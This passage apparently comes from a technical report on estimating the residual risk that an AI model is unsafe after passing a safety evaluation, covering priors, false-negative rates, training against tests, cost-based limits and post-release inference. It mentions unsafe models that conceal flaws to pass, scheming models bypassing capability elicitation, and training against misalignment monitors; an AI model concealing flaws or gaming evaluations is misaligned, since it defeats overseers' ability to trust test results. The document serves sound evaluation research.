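If an evaluation has tested many models, the share that failed says something about how many were unsafe. Failures include false alarms and leave out false passes, so the fail rate f has to be corrected for both:

f = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

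π = (f − α) / (1 − β − α)

If 8% of models fail and the error rates match the running example, the prevalence is 3/75, or 4.0%. It would be 3.3% if β were 5%, and 6.7% if β were 50%.

A developer who uses this estimate as the prior uses β twice, first to estimate the prior and then to calculate the residual risk after a pass. If 8% of models fail, the residual risk is 0.18% when β is 5%, 0.87% when it is 20%, and 3.6% when it is 50%. A tenfold range in β therefore produces a twentyfold range in the residual risk.

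The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate α, which hardly matters when a developer interprets a single pass. The estimated prevalence would be 8.9% if α were 1% instead of 5%, and zero if α were 8%, because false alarms would then account for every failure. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) shows that the interval for prevalence does not shrink to zero width however many people are tested, because the test's error rates are uncertain. It recommends putting effort into measuring those rates, especially the false-positive rate, wherever prevalence is likely to be low.

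There are also too few frontier models to estimate the fail rate precisely. Two failures among 25 models give a fail rate of 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 26%. Even if β and α were known exactly, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 28%, and the residual risk from zero to 7.6%. With 200 failures among 2,500 models, the prevalence would lie between roughly 2.5% and 5.5%, but nobody has that many frontier models to test. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) adds that the method estimates an average for the population more than the probability for any one member. A developer that knows its new model is the most capable of the 25 has reason to depart from that average.

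The estimator fails when an evaluation finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the judge flagged none, the corrected estimate was zero or less. If every model a developer has tested has passed, the formula with the running example's error rates gives a prevalence of −6.7%. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but a prior of zero would make the residual risk zero whatever the evaluation found.

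When failures are plentiful, analysts can include uncertainty about error rates in their prevalence estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on 164 pairs, then recalculated the corrected prevalence 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing the papers and choosing error rates consistent with those 164 pairs. They used the spread of the results as the uncertainty interval. The method assumes that the error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs. This assumption is harder to accept for AI safety evaluations, because unsafe models that conceal their flaws pass far more often than other unsafe models.

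### Asking experts

When counts are missing, engineers have long relied on structured expert judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, see a summary of the others' responses, and revise over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. For each risk within their expertise, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses by 2030.

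On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% probability of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12% if they adopted pragmatic safeguards. The 95% interval around the first figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only uncertainty about the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues report that individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. Forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, though under a stricter definition.

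In an earlier survey, from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave widely differing estimates of the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). If experts disagreed this much about whether one model was unsafe, the choice between median and mean would change the residual risk considerably. In the running example, a prior of 5% leaves a residual risk of 1.1% after a pass, while a prior of 16.2% leaves 3.9%.

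The result also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event on the subject a similar question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk are more worried than their peers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says surveys may instead overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It also reports that rewording a question can change the answers substantially.

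A larger problem is that none of these surveys estimates π. The probability of a catastrophe by 2030 depends on every AI system in the world, the people who use them and the institutions that might stop them. It could be high even if any given model were probably safe, because there will be many models, or low even if a given model were probably unsafe, because other safeguards might hold. A developer who used the 21.5% as a prior would be using the probability of a catastrophe in place of the probability that one model is unsafe.

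A developer could instead ask experts to estimate the probability for its specific model, given the model's size, training and any results so far. It could also split the question into parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for misuse scenarios, asking experts for a best guess and a confidence interval for each parameter under a protocol designed to reduce overconfidence. For the prior, experts might give a 20% chance that training left the model with an unwanted goal and a 30% chance that it would act on such a goal if it had one, which multiply to 6%. Jackson and colleagues caution that finer detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the evidence for each part is thin. They also note that few people know both AI and the relevant area of risk well enough to give meaningful estimates, and that experts struggle without data to calibrate against.

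### Asking language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built a Delphi panel from 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, assigning each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers, and answered again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

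Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's. The researchers then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold in a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and so bypass the fine-tuning meant to bring out their abilities.

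That 19% is close in subject to the prior a developer needs, but the panel was assessing a template rather than a particular model. Barrett and colleagues reran the procedure ten times, and the answers varied with a standard deviation of about five points. They value this reproducibility because human assessors often vary widely, but a panel can also make the same mistake in every run. Its fifty members are copies of one model with the same training data, and giving them different job titles doesn't make their errors independent.

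Even agreement between different models may be weak evidence that their answers are accurate. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably repeat what people have written. A developer who treated the narrow spread as a sign of precision would therefore be much too confident.

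Lorenz and Fritz's panels predicted hacking scores well, which is encouraging for priors about capabilities. But the panel members' uncertainty ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts, the language models agreed with the humans on most quantities and diverged most where every panel was least certain. Nobody can score predictions about a disposition to deceive in the way hacking predictions were scored, because there are no known outcomes to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues also object that the method is circular, since the models giving the estimates share architectures with the models being assessed, and more capable ones might bias their answers strategically.

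### Training against the evaluation

Any prior describes models produced in a certain way. If a developer uses the evaluation's results as a training signal until the model passes, both π and β can change.

In the running example, 80 of the 100 unsafe models would fail. If the developer trains every failing model until it passes, training removes the dangerous property from some of the 80 and only the signs that the evaluation detects from the others. The 20 unsafe models that passed at first remain unchanged.

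| Share of the 80 that training makes safe | Unsafe models afterwards, out of 1,000 | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 60 | 6.0% |
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% |

A developer who kept using the old figures would report 2.3% in every row. In the middle row, the prior has fallen from 10% to 6%, but β has risen from 20% to 100% because every unsafe model now passes. The training may have made the model safer, but a pass no longer provides any information about whether it is safe. OpenAI's training against scheming left the same ambiguity.

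*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) contrasts training against a misalignment test with using the test only to reject models. In its thought experiment, 90% of models are misaligned, and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another training idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If the developer instead trains against the test, and misaligned models need only a slight change to pass it, the chance that the resulting model is aligned is probably still 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% figure is a judgement about how training behaves, not a mathematical result.

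The 50% also depends on each training idea having an independent chance of working, as one reader of the post objected. The running example has the same problem if a developer's training method makes either all of its models unsafe or none of them, because one model's failure is then evidence that the next is unsafe too. A failure multiplies the odds that the models are unsafe by 16 (0.80 / 0.05), and a pass by the next model multiplies them by 0.21. With a prior of 10%, the second model has a 27% chance of being unsafe, compared with 2.3% if no model had failed before it. A developer that retrains after a failure should therefore report how many models it discarded.

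Some researchers think training against imperfect tests is often worthwhile. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that it can help produce the behaviour developers want. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals correlated with alignment. It recommends training on some and holding others in reserve, because how well a developer can still measure alignment depends on what was left out of training. A developer who follows this advice needs to measure β for the reserved evaluation on planted-flaw models that have been through the same training, because rates measured before that training no longer apply.

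### When no prior seems defensible

A critic could conclude that no prior is defensible for a new kind of system. Reference classes are arbitrary, too few failures have occurred to correct a prior, and experts disagree with no outcomes to check their estimates against. The underlying difficulty, as Jackson and colleagues describe it for models of catastrophic risk, is that nobody can show such a model is valid until it has been checked against the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

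A 50% prior is not a neutral starting point, because it depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing about a model might give "safe" and "unsafe" equal probability. They could just as reasonably give equal probability to "safe", "dangerous at hacking" and "dangerous in biology", which would make the prior probability that the model is unsafe 67%. After a pass, the residual risk is 17.4% with the first prior and 30% with the second, although the person's knowledge is the same.

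One reply is to report a range, as with an uncertain β. If nobody can rule out priors between 1% and 30%, the residual risk in the running example lies between 0.2% and 8.3%. That is enough for a decision if the whole range falls on one side of the limit. Otherwise the developer has to narrow the range or treat its upper end as the risk. If β could also be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the range widens to between 0.05% and 18%, which is too wide for most decisions.

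The other reply is to reverse the calculation. The developer starts with the highest residual risk it would accept, ρ*, and works out the highest prior compatible with it:

highest prior odds = ρ* / (1 − ρ*) × (1 − α) / β

For a limit of 1% in the running example, this is 1/99 × 4.75, or 0.048, which corresponds to a prior of 4.6%. With α at 5% throughout:

| Limit on residual risk | Highest prior if β is 5% | If β is 20% | If β is 50% |
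|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 16% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.47% | 0.19% |

People who can't agree on a prior may still agree on whether it is below 4.6%. If one assessor says 0.5% and another says 3%, both can accept the claim that the residual risk is below 1%. According to the table, a third assessor who says 10% could accept that claim if the evaluation had a β of 5%, but not if it had a β of 20%. The bottom row also makes overconfident claims easy to spot. A developer who claims a residual risk below 0.1% with a β of 20% must have believed before testing that the chance of danger was under one in 200.

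Someone unsure of their prior should average the priors they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each is, and compare the result with the limit. A small chance of a high prior can raise this average far above their best guess. For example, a person who is 90% sure that the right prior is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%, has an average of 5.9%, which is over the limit of 4.6%.

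The reversed calculation shows what the people who must accept the claim would have to believe, but it doesn't supply a prior, and those people can still be wrong. After a model is released, assessors can combine further evidence from its operating record with a deliberately cautious prior.

Some developers may prefer to report only that the model passed, without a prior. The likelihood ratio of 0.21 doesn't depend on the prior, but developers need one to compare that ratio with a limit on residual risk. The measures of evidential weight that Barrett and colleagues discuss also require a prior. One of them is the probability of a claim after the evidence minus its probability before. In the running example, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe by 7.7 percentage points if it starts at 90%, but by only 0.8 points if it starts at 99%. A developer who releases a model under a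 1% limit because it passed an evaluation that catches 80% of unsafe models has assumed a prior of 4.6% or less, whether or not the safety case includes one.

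## How do the unequal costs of a false pass and a false alarm set the acceptable risk?

The 1% limit on residual risk used so far was arbitrary. One way to choose a limit is to compare the losses from the two kinds of mistake. A false pass puts an unsafe model into use, while a false alarm delays or blocks a safe and useful one. The loss from a false pass is usually much larger, so the expected loss from releasing a passing model can outweigh the expected benefit even when the probability that it is unsafe is small.

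### The cost-based limit

Suppose that releasing a safe model gains B and releasing an unsafe one loses L, both compared with releasing nothing. A model that has passed is safe with probability 1 − ρ and unsafe with probability ρ, so releasing it gains (1 − ρ)B − ρL on average. This is positive only if:

ρ < B / (B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the limit is 1%, and the running example's 2.3% exceeds it. Of the 875 models that pass, releasing the 855 safe ones gains 855B and releasing the 20 unsafe ones loses 1,980B. The developer would do better to release none of them, even though 97.7% are safe. The same pass would justify release if L were less than about 43 times B.

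*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a parallel rule that is standard in medicine. A doctor with no further tests available treats a patient if the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment and the harm is what a healthy patient loses. Withholding an AI model corresponds to treating the patient, and the two formulas are the same if L is the benefit and B is the harm.

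Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the medical rule goes wrong if the definition of the disease includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because the outcome then counts in both the probability and the loss. The same error can occur with AI models. Suppose one unsafe model in ten would cause a disaster with a loss of 990B and the other nine would break even, so L averages 99B. If a developer instead defined "unsafe" as "would cause the disaster", L would be 990B, but the prior probability would be a tenth as large. Combining the first definition's prior with the second definition's loss overstates the danger tenfold, and the opposite mix understates it tenfold.

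The limit also depends on whose gains and losses count. A developer receives much of B, while the public bears much of L. If the developer bore only a tenth of the loss, its own limit would be 9.2%, and it would release some models whose risk exceeds the 1% limit for society as a whole.

### The break-even false-negative rate

Rearranging the formula for ρ gives the break-even false-negative rate, the highest β at which a passing model still meets a limit ρ*:

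β* = ρ* / (1 − ρ*) × (1 − π)(1 − α) / π

In the running example, this is 8.6% for a 1% limit and 0.86% for a 0.1% limit. To show at 95% confidence that β is no higher, the evaluation would have to catch 34 known-unsafe models without a miss for the first limit and 349 for the second. Other priors change these requirements a great deal:

| Prior π | β* for a 1% limit | Models caught, no misses | β* for a 0.1% limit | Models caught, no misses |
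|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 9 | 3.1% | 96 |
| 10% | 8.6% | 34 | 0.86% | 349 |
| 30% | 2.2% | 133 | 0.22% | 1,349 |

If the evaluation misses one model, the number of models required rises from 34 to 54. AuditBench has 56 models with planted flaws, so an evaluation that caught all of them could support the 1% limit at a 10% prior, if the models were independent and resembled the unsafe models that arise in training. Even then, it could not support the 0.1% limit.

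Even after 34 catches without a miss, a 5% doubt about the bound on β remains. The conservative rule of Bishop and colleagues assumes that β is 100% if the bound is wrong. Under this rule, a developer who is 95% sure of the bound needs 77 catches without a miss to guarantee a residual risk of at most 1%. No number of catches is enough for the 0.1% limit at 95% confidence, because the 5% doubt alone exceeds 0.86%, the largest β that limit allows. The developer would have to be more than 99.1% sure of the bound.

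### Choosing the pass mark

Most evaluations produce a score, and someone chooses the mark above which a model counts as dangerous and fails. A stricter mark lowers β and raises α. The best mark minimises the average cost of both mistakes:

πβL + (1 − π)αB

Provost and Fawcett use this formula to compare tests in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. In their example, ordinary cases outnumber target cases by five to one. If both errors cost the same, one more percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if the test catches at least five more percentage points of the target cases. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, a fifth of a point is enough. In the running example with L at 99B, the figure is one eleventh of a point.

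How far to tighten the mark depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe models overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, placed so that one possible mark gives the running example's error rates. For 1,000 models:

| α | β | False passes | False alarms | Total cost | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20 | 45 | 2,025B | 2.3% |
| 10% | 11% | 11 | 90 | 1,220B | 1.4% |
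| 20% | 5% | 5 | 180 | 675B | 0.69% |
| 39% | 1.4% | 1.4 | 351 | 486B | 0.25% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 0.3 | 540 | 570B | 0.09% |

The lowest-cost mark fails 39% of safe models. A stricter mark would lower the residual risk further, but the extra false alarms would cost more than preventing the extra false passes would save. Releasing nothing would cost 900B, less than half the cost of the original mark.

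The pass mark that minimizes expected loss is stricter than the 1% limit alone would require, because the limit applies to the average passing model. With α at 20%, the average risk is already below 1%, but models that only just pass are much riskier than average. Such a model has a 1% chance of being unsafe at the loss-minimizing mark, compared with 23% at the original mark. A developer who knows a model's score should therefore use it, since a pass alone doesn't distinguish a borderline result from a comfortable one.

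Real developers rarely know the curve well, and a stricter mark may not help against concealment. If 20 of the 100 unsafe models behave exactly like safe ones under testing, neither repeated tests nor a stricter mark can bring the residual risk below about 2.2%, so no mark meets the 1% limit.

A conventional error threshold can be too strict for one use and too lax for another. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which US drug approval standards would minimise the expected harm from wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. For pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no existing therapy, they calculated that the best figure was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that 2.5% was too lenient.

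A developer who can't estimate L can cap one error rate and minimise the other, which Provost and Fawcett call the Neyman–Pearson criterion. Capping β at 5% in the table gives the mark with a 20% false-alarm rate. This method needs neither costs nor a prior, but it doesn't guarantee an acceptable residual risk. With a prior of 30% instead of 10%, the same mark leaves a residual risk of 2.6%.

### When the range includes the limit

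Suppose a developer can say only that β lies between 5% and 50%. The residual risk is then between 0.58% and 5.5%, a range that includes the 1% limit. If the whole range were on one side of the limit, the same action would be better at every possible β, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists against choosing an action when another is better however things turn out. Here the better action depends on β. For 1,000 models tested, releasing those that pass gains 360B if β is 5% and loses 4,095B if it is 50%, while releasing none gains and loses nothing.

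Three common rules can give different answers. The table adds a narrower range in which releasing gains 657B at best and loses 135B at worst.

| Range for β | Expected value, both ends equally likely | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 50% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| 2% to 10% | Release | Withhold | Release |

Acting on the expected value means giving each possible β a probability and using the mean. If only the two ends of the wider range are possible, the developer should release only if the probability of the high value is below about 8%. *Rational decision making in medicine* defends this approach by arguing that no rival theory of choice meets every formal axiom of rationality. The main objection is that the approach requires probabilities that a developer with only a range for β can't defend.

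The worst-case rule, also called maximin, chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it considers only each action's worst outcome. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), doctors who use this rule to choose between treatments ignore the results of the clinical trial. A developer would have a similar problem. No number of caught unsafe models strictly rules out a β of 50%, so a developer who considers every possible value of β would withhold the model regardless of the evidence.

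An action's regret is how far it falls short of the best action in hindsight, and minimax regret selects the action whose greatest regret is smallest. In the narrower range, the greatest regret is 135B from releasing and the 657B forgone from withholding, so the rule selects release. With these two actions, the rule always gives the same answer as treating the midpoint of the range for β as the true value, so a developer who uses it to avoid choosing probabilities still acts as if it had chosen them. The midpoint is 6% in the narrower range, below the break-even 8.6%, and 27.5% in the wider one, where the rule selects withholding.

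The main objection to minimax regret, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the developer in the narrower range could also rebuild the evaluation, which would gain 600B if β is 10% but lose 100B in unnecessary delay if β is 2%. The greatest regret is now 735B for releasing, 657B for withholding and 757B for rebuilding. Withholding has the smallest of these, so the developer should switch to it from releasing, even though the added option, rebuilding, is rejected. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that this does not lead anyone to choose an action that is worse in every case, and cites Amartya Sen's argument that violating an axiom against such switches is not enough to condemn a rule. Minimax regret can also be difficult to apply, because it can have many solutions when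 the data give only a range for the unknown quantity, as *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows.

*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) concludes that no universal concept of optimality exists for such decisions. A developer should at least choose its decision rule before seeing the evaluation result, so that it can't pick whichever rule permits release. The choice of rule hardly matters in the wider range, because L is so much larger than B that only strong confidence in a low β would justify release.

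### Limits set directly as probabilities

Some harms are so large or irreversible that nobody can credibly estimate L. If one assessor thinks a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 times B and another thinks 100,000 times, their limits are 0.1% and 0.001%. Treating the loss as infinite does not help, because the limit would then be zero and no evaluation could justify a release.

Other industries often express risk limits as probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold and contrasts it with a capability threshold, which triggers safety measures when a model can do something dangerous. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable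 above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

A risk threshold limits the probability of harm, so a developer has to convert it into a limit on ρ. Suppose the threshold for a particular catastrophe is one in 10,000 per year, and an unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing it in a year. The limit on ρ is then 1%. A threshold of one in a million would lower the limit to 0.01%, and the evaluation in the running example would have to catch about 3,500 unsafe models without a miss. Risk also accumulates across models, even if each one meets its limit. If a developer releases ten models a year, each with an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is nearly 10%.

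Choosing the probability is still a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. They recommend a larger safety margin for more consequential and irreversible harms. The Dutch nuclear industry applies such a margin by requiring that an accident that kills ten times as many people be 100 times less likely.

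Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI models without determining them. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for now. They also argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, because the public bears much of the harm.

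In a newer proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected harm from misuse using the number of attacks per year, their chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They compare the result with the $1 billion figure in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. Under their central assumptions for cyberattacks, a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would stay below that figure only if effective exposure fell to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. They stress that the inputs are their own illustrative estimates, and that California's figure applies to a single incident while theirs is an annual total. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

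Anterola and colleagues' lowest threshold for cyberattacks does not depend on the dollar estimate. A model crosses it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least once in a fixed number of attempts, within a fixed computing budget. This is easier to audit than a probability of catastrophe, but the test can still produce false negatives. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row. Like Koessler and colleagues, they intend their thresholds to inform release decisions without settling them.

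AI developers have mostly avoided stating an acceptable probability. Their criteria usually use capabilities as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for quantitative risk tolerance because the framework referred only to "severe harm" and didn't define it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that arms-race logic has taken the place of a risk tolerance accepted by society and has lowered safety standards. The cost-based limit is also vulnerable to this, because a developer can always claim that a rival's release has reduced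 L or raised the cost of waiting.

### The cost of too much caution

False alarms also harm people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that a safe model would have helped to find. Excessive caution can also undermine the evaluation itself. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that evaluations that handle uncertainty too conservatively risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

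The lowest-cost pass mark in the earlier table shows how this could happen. It fails about 450 of the 1,000 models, and 78% of those are safe. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to overrule the test. If they release 10% of the failing models at random, they add about ten unsafe models to the 1.4 that passed. The residual risk among released models then rises from 0.25% to 1.9%, well above the 0.69% from a looser mark that staff always follow.

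Caution added at several stages also accumulates. An analyst who doubles both the prior and the false-negative rate in the running example to be cautious will report a residual risk of 9.5% instead of 2.3%. If a manager then compares this with a limit that already includes a safety margin, nobody can tell how cautious the decision is. It is better to estimate π and β without deliberate exaggeration, include their uncertainty in the calculation, and use L or the limit to give bad outcomes extra weight.

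A developer can usually correct a false alarm but may be unable to undo a false pass. The loss from a false alarm, B, equals the full value of a safe model only if failing the evaluation blocks the model permanently. If the developer can test further and release the model a few months later, that loss might be a tenth as large. If the loss from a false pass, L, stays at 99 times the original B, the limit on residual risk then falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance to wait and learn more therefore justifies a stricter limit, as long as the further tests can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

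A developer can also choose an option between full release and no release. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer deploys the assistant only if its estimated risk is below a threshold, and strengthens the safeguards if the risk later approaches that threshold. Restricting access is the extreme form of strengthening safeguards. Suppose that releasing a model only to vetted users halves B and cuts L to a tenth of its value. The cost-based limit then rises to 4.8%, and the running example's 2.3% meets it. The developer would have to show that vetting reduces the loss that much. Such a large reduction is doubtful if an unsafe model could do most of its damage through a single user or by acting on its own.

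## How should the claim change once the model is in use?

A developer that releases a model with a residual risk ρ of 2.3% soon gains new evidence from whether the model fails in use. A second calculation starts from ρ and takes into account the number of uses without a failure. A use might be one conversation or one task, and a failure is any harm that the safety case is meant to rule out.

The calculation needs a prior distribution for the model's failure rate, and few people can defend a complete one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly where they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Assessors of critical software see few products and rarely learn those products' true failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors state only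 the beliefs they can defend, consider every prior that fits those beliefs, and use whichever gives the worst conclusion. The method began with the 2011 paper in which Bishop and colleagues set out the conservative rule for β, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars.

### The worst prior

Suppose for now that a safe model never fails and an unsafe one fails at some unknown rate. Based on the evaluation, the assessor states only one belief, that the model is safe with probability 1 − ρ. The remaining probability ρ could all be on one failure rate or spread over many.

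Put all of it on one rate, q. An unsafe model then completes n independent uses without failing with probability (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next use fails is:

ρq(1 − q)^n / (1 − ρ + ρ(1 − q)^n)

With ρ at 2.3% and 1,000 uses without a failure, the answer depends on q:

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Probability that the model is unsafe | Chance that the next use fails |
|---|---|---|
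| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 0.01 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.85% | 8.5 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.1% | 2.1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3% | 0.2 in a million |

A model that fails often would almost certainly have failed already, and one that fails very rarely is unlikely to fail on the next use. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in n uses. There q(1 − q)^n reaches its maximum, which is always below 1/(en), where e is 2.718. The denominator is at least 1 − ρ, so:

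chance that the next use fails ≤ ρ / ((1 − ρ)en)

In the example this is about 9 in a million. Spreading ρ over several failure rates can't raise the result above the limit, because the average of q(1 − q)^n can't exceed its maximum. The worst prior therefore has only two points, with 97.7% of the probability at zero and 2.3% at one failure in about 1,000 uses. The formula gives a slightly higher limit than the exact calculation. For a system with a 90% prior probability of being fault-free and 1,000 clean uses, it gives 41 in a million, while Bishop and colleagues calculate 39. Bishop and Bloomfield had earlier derived a limit of the same form, showing that a program with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et) after a time t in use.

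An assessor can use the worst prior without believing it. Salako and Muhammad describe such priors as cautious interpretations of the evidence that are consistent with the assessor's beliefs but do not represent them.

A prior that looks more pessimistic can lead to a much more optimistic result. Suppose the assessor thinks an unsafe model is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0% to 100%, which averages 50%. After 1,000 clean uses, the chance that the next one fails is 0.02 in a million, about 370 times lower than in the worst case. The chance is so low because the prior put most of its weight on high failure rates, which a few clean uses rule out. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this prior, a common way to express ignorance, looks more conservative than it is.

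### From the next use to the next million

A record of use without failures limits the chance of failure on the next use, but it can't guarantee a lower probability that the model is unsafe. If unsafe models fail once in 100,000 uses, the residual risk is still 2.3% after 1,000 clean uses. An assessor who hasn't ruled out even rarer failures can't guarantee a residual risk below 2.3%, however long the clean record is. A developer who wants credit for the record should therefore claim a limit on the chance of failure over a stated number of future uses.

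After 1,000 clean uses, the worst-case limits are:

| Future uses | Chance of at least one failure is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009% |
| 1,000 | 0.58% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3% |

Each row has its own worst-case prior, with a lower failure rate when there are more future uses. The chance of a failure over a million uses is at most 2.3%, because only an unsafe model can fail. Treating those uses as independent risks of 9 in a million each would wrongly make a failure almost certain.

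The limit depends on the ratio of future uses to past uses. A pilot of 1,000 uses adds almost nothing to the evaluation if a million uses follow. If the developer expands access in stages, each with as many uses as all the earlier ones combined, the chance of a failure in the next stage is at most 0.58% each time. Strigini (2023) explains the effect with a system that has a 10% chance of being worse than claimed. Even if the system is worse than claimed, the longer it operates safely, the less bad it can be.

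### When safe does not mean perfect

An evaluation rarely supports the belief that a model never fails. Bishop and colleagues contrast two experts. One thinks the designers of a simple, formally checked system may have got it completely right, while the other knows that a complex system will eventually fail but expects failures to be rare. Large AI models are much closer to the complex system.

The assessor can instead allow safe models a small failure rate, y, which raises the limit by about y. If y is one in 100,000, the limit after 1,000 clean uses rises from 9 to about 19 in a million, and further clean use can't bring it below 10 in a million. If the evaluation shows only that safe models fail in less than 1% of uses, the limit stays above 1% however many clean uses follow. The developer then needs evidence for a stronger prior belief before conservative inference can help.

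Self-driving cars have the same difficulty, because nobody can prove that their machine-learning software is correct. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) suggest basing prior confidence on simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. An AI developer could similarly count a harm as a failure only if it gets past access limits and other safeguards. The prior would then depend partly on components that engineers can check more thoroughly than they can check the model.

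### How many miles without a death

Zhao and colleagues ask how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. An earlier RAND Corporation study used classical statistics, with no prior, and its method gives 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues instead use a prior based on the assessor's confidence that the cars meet an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than humans.

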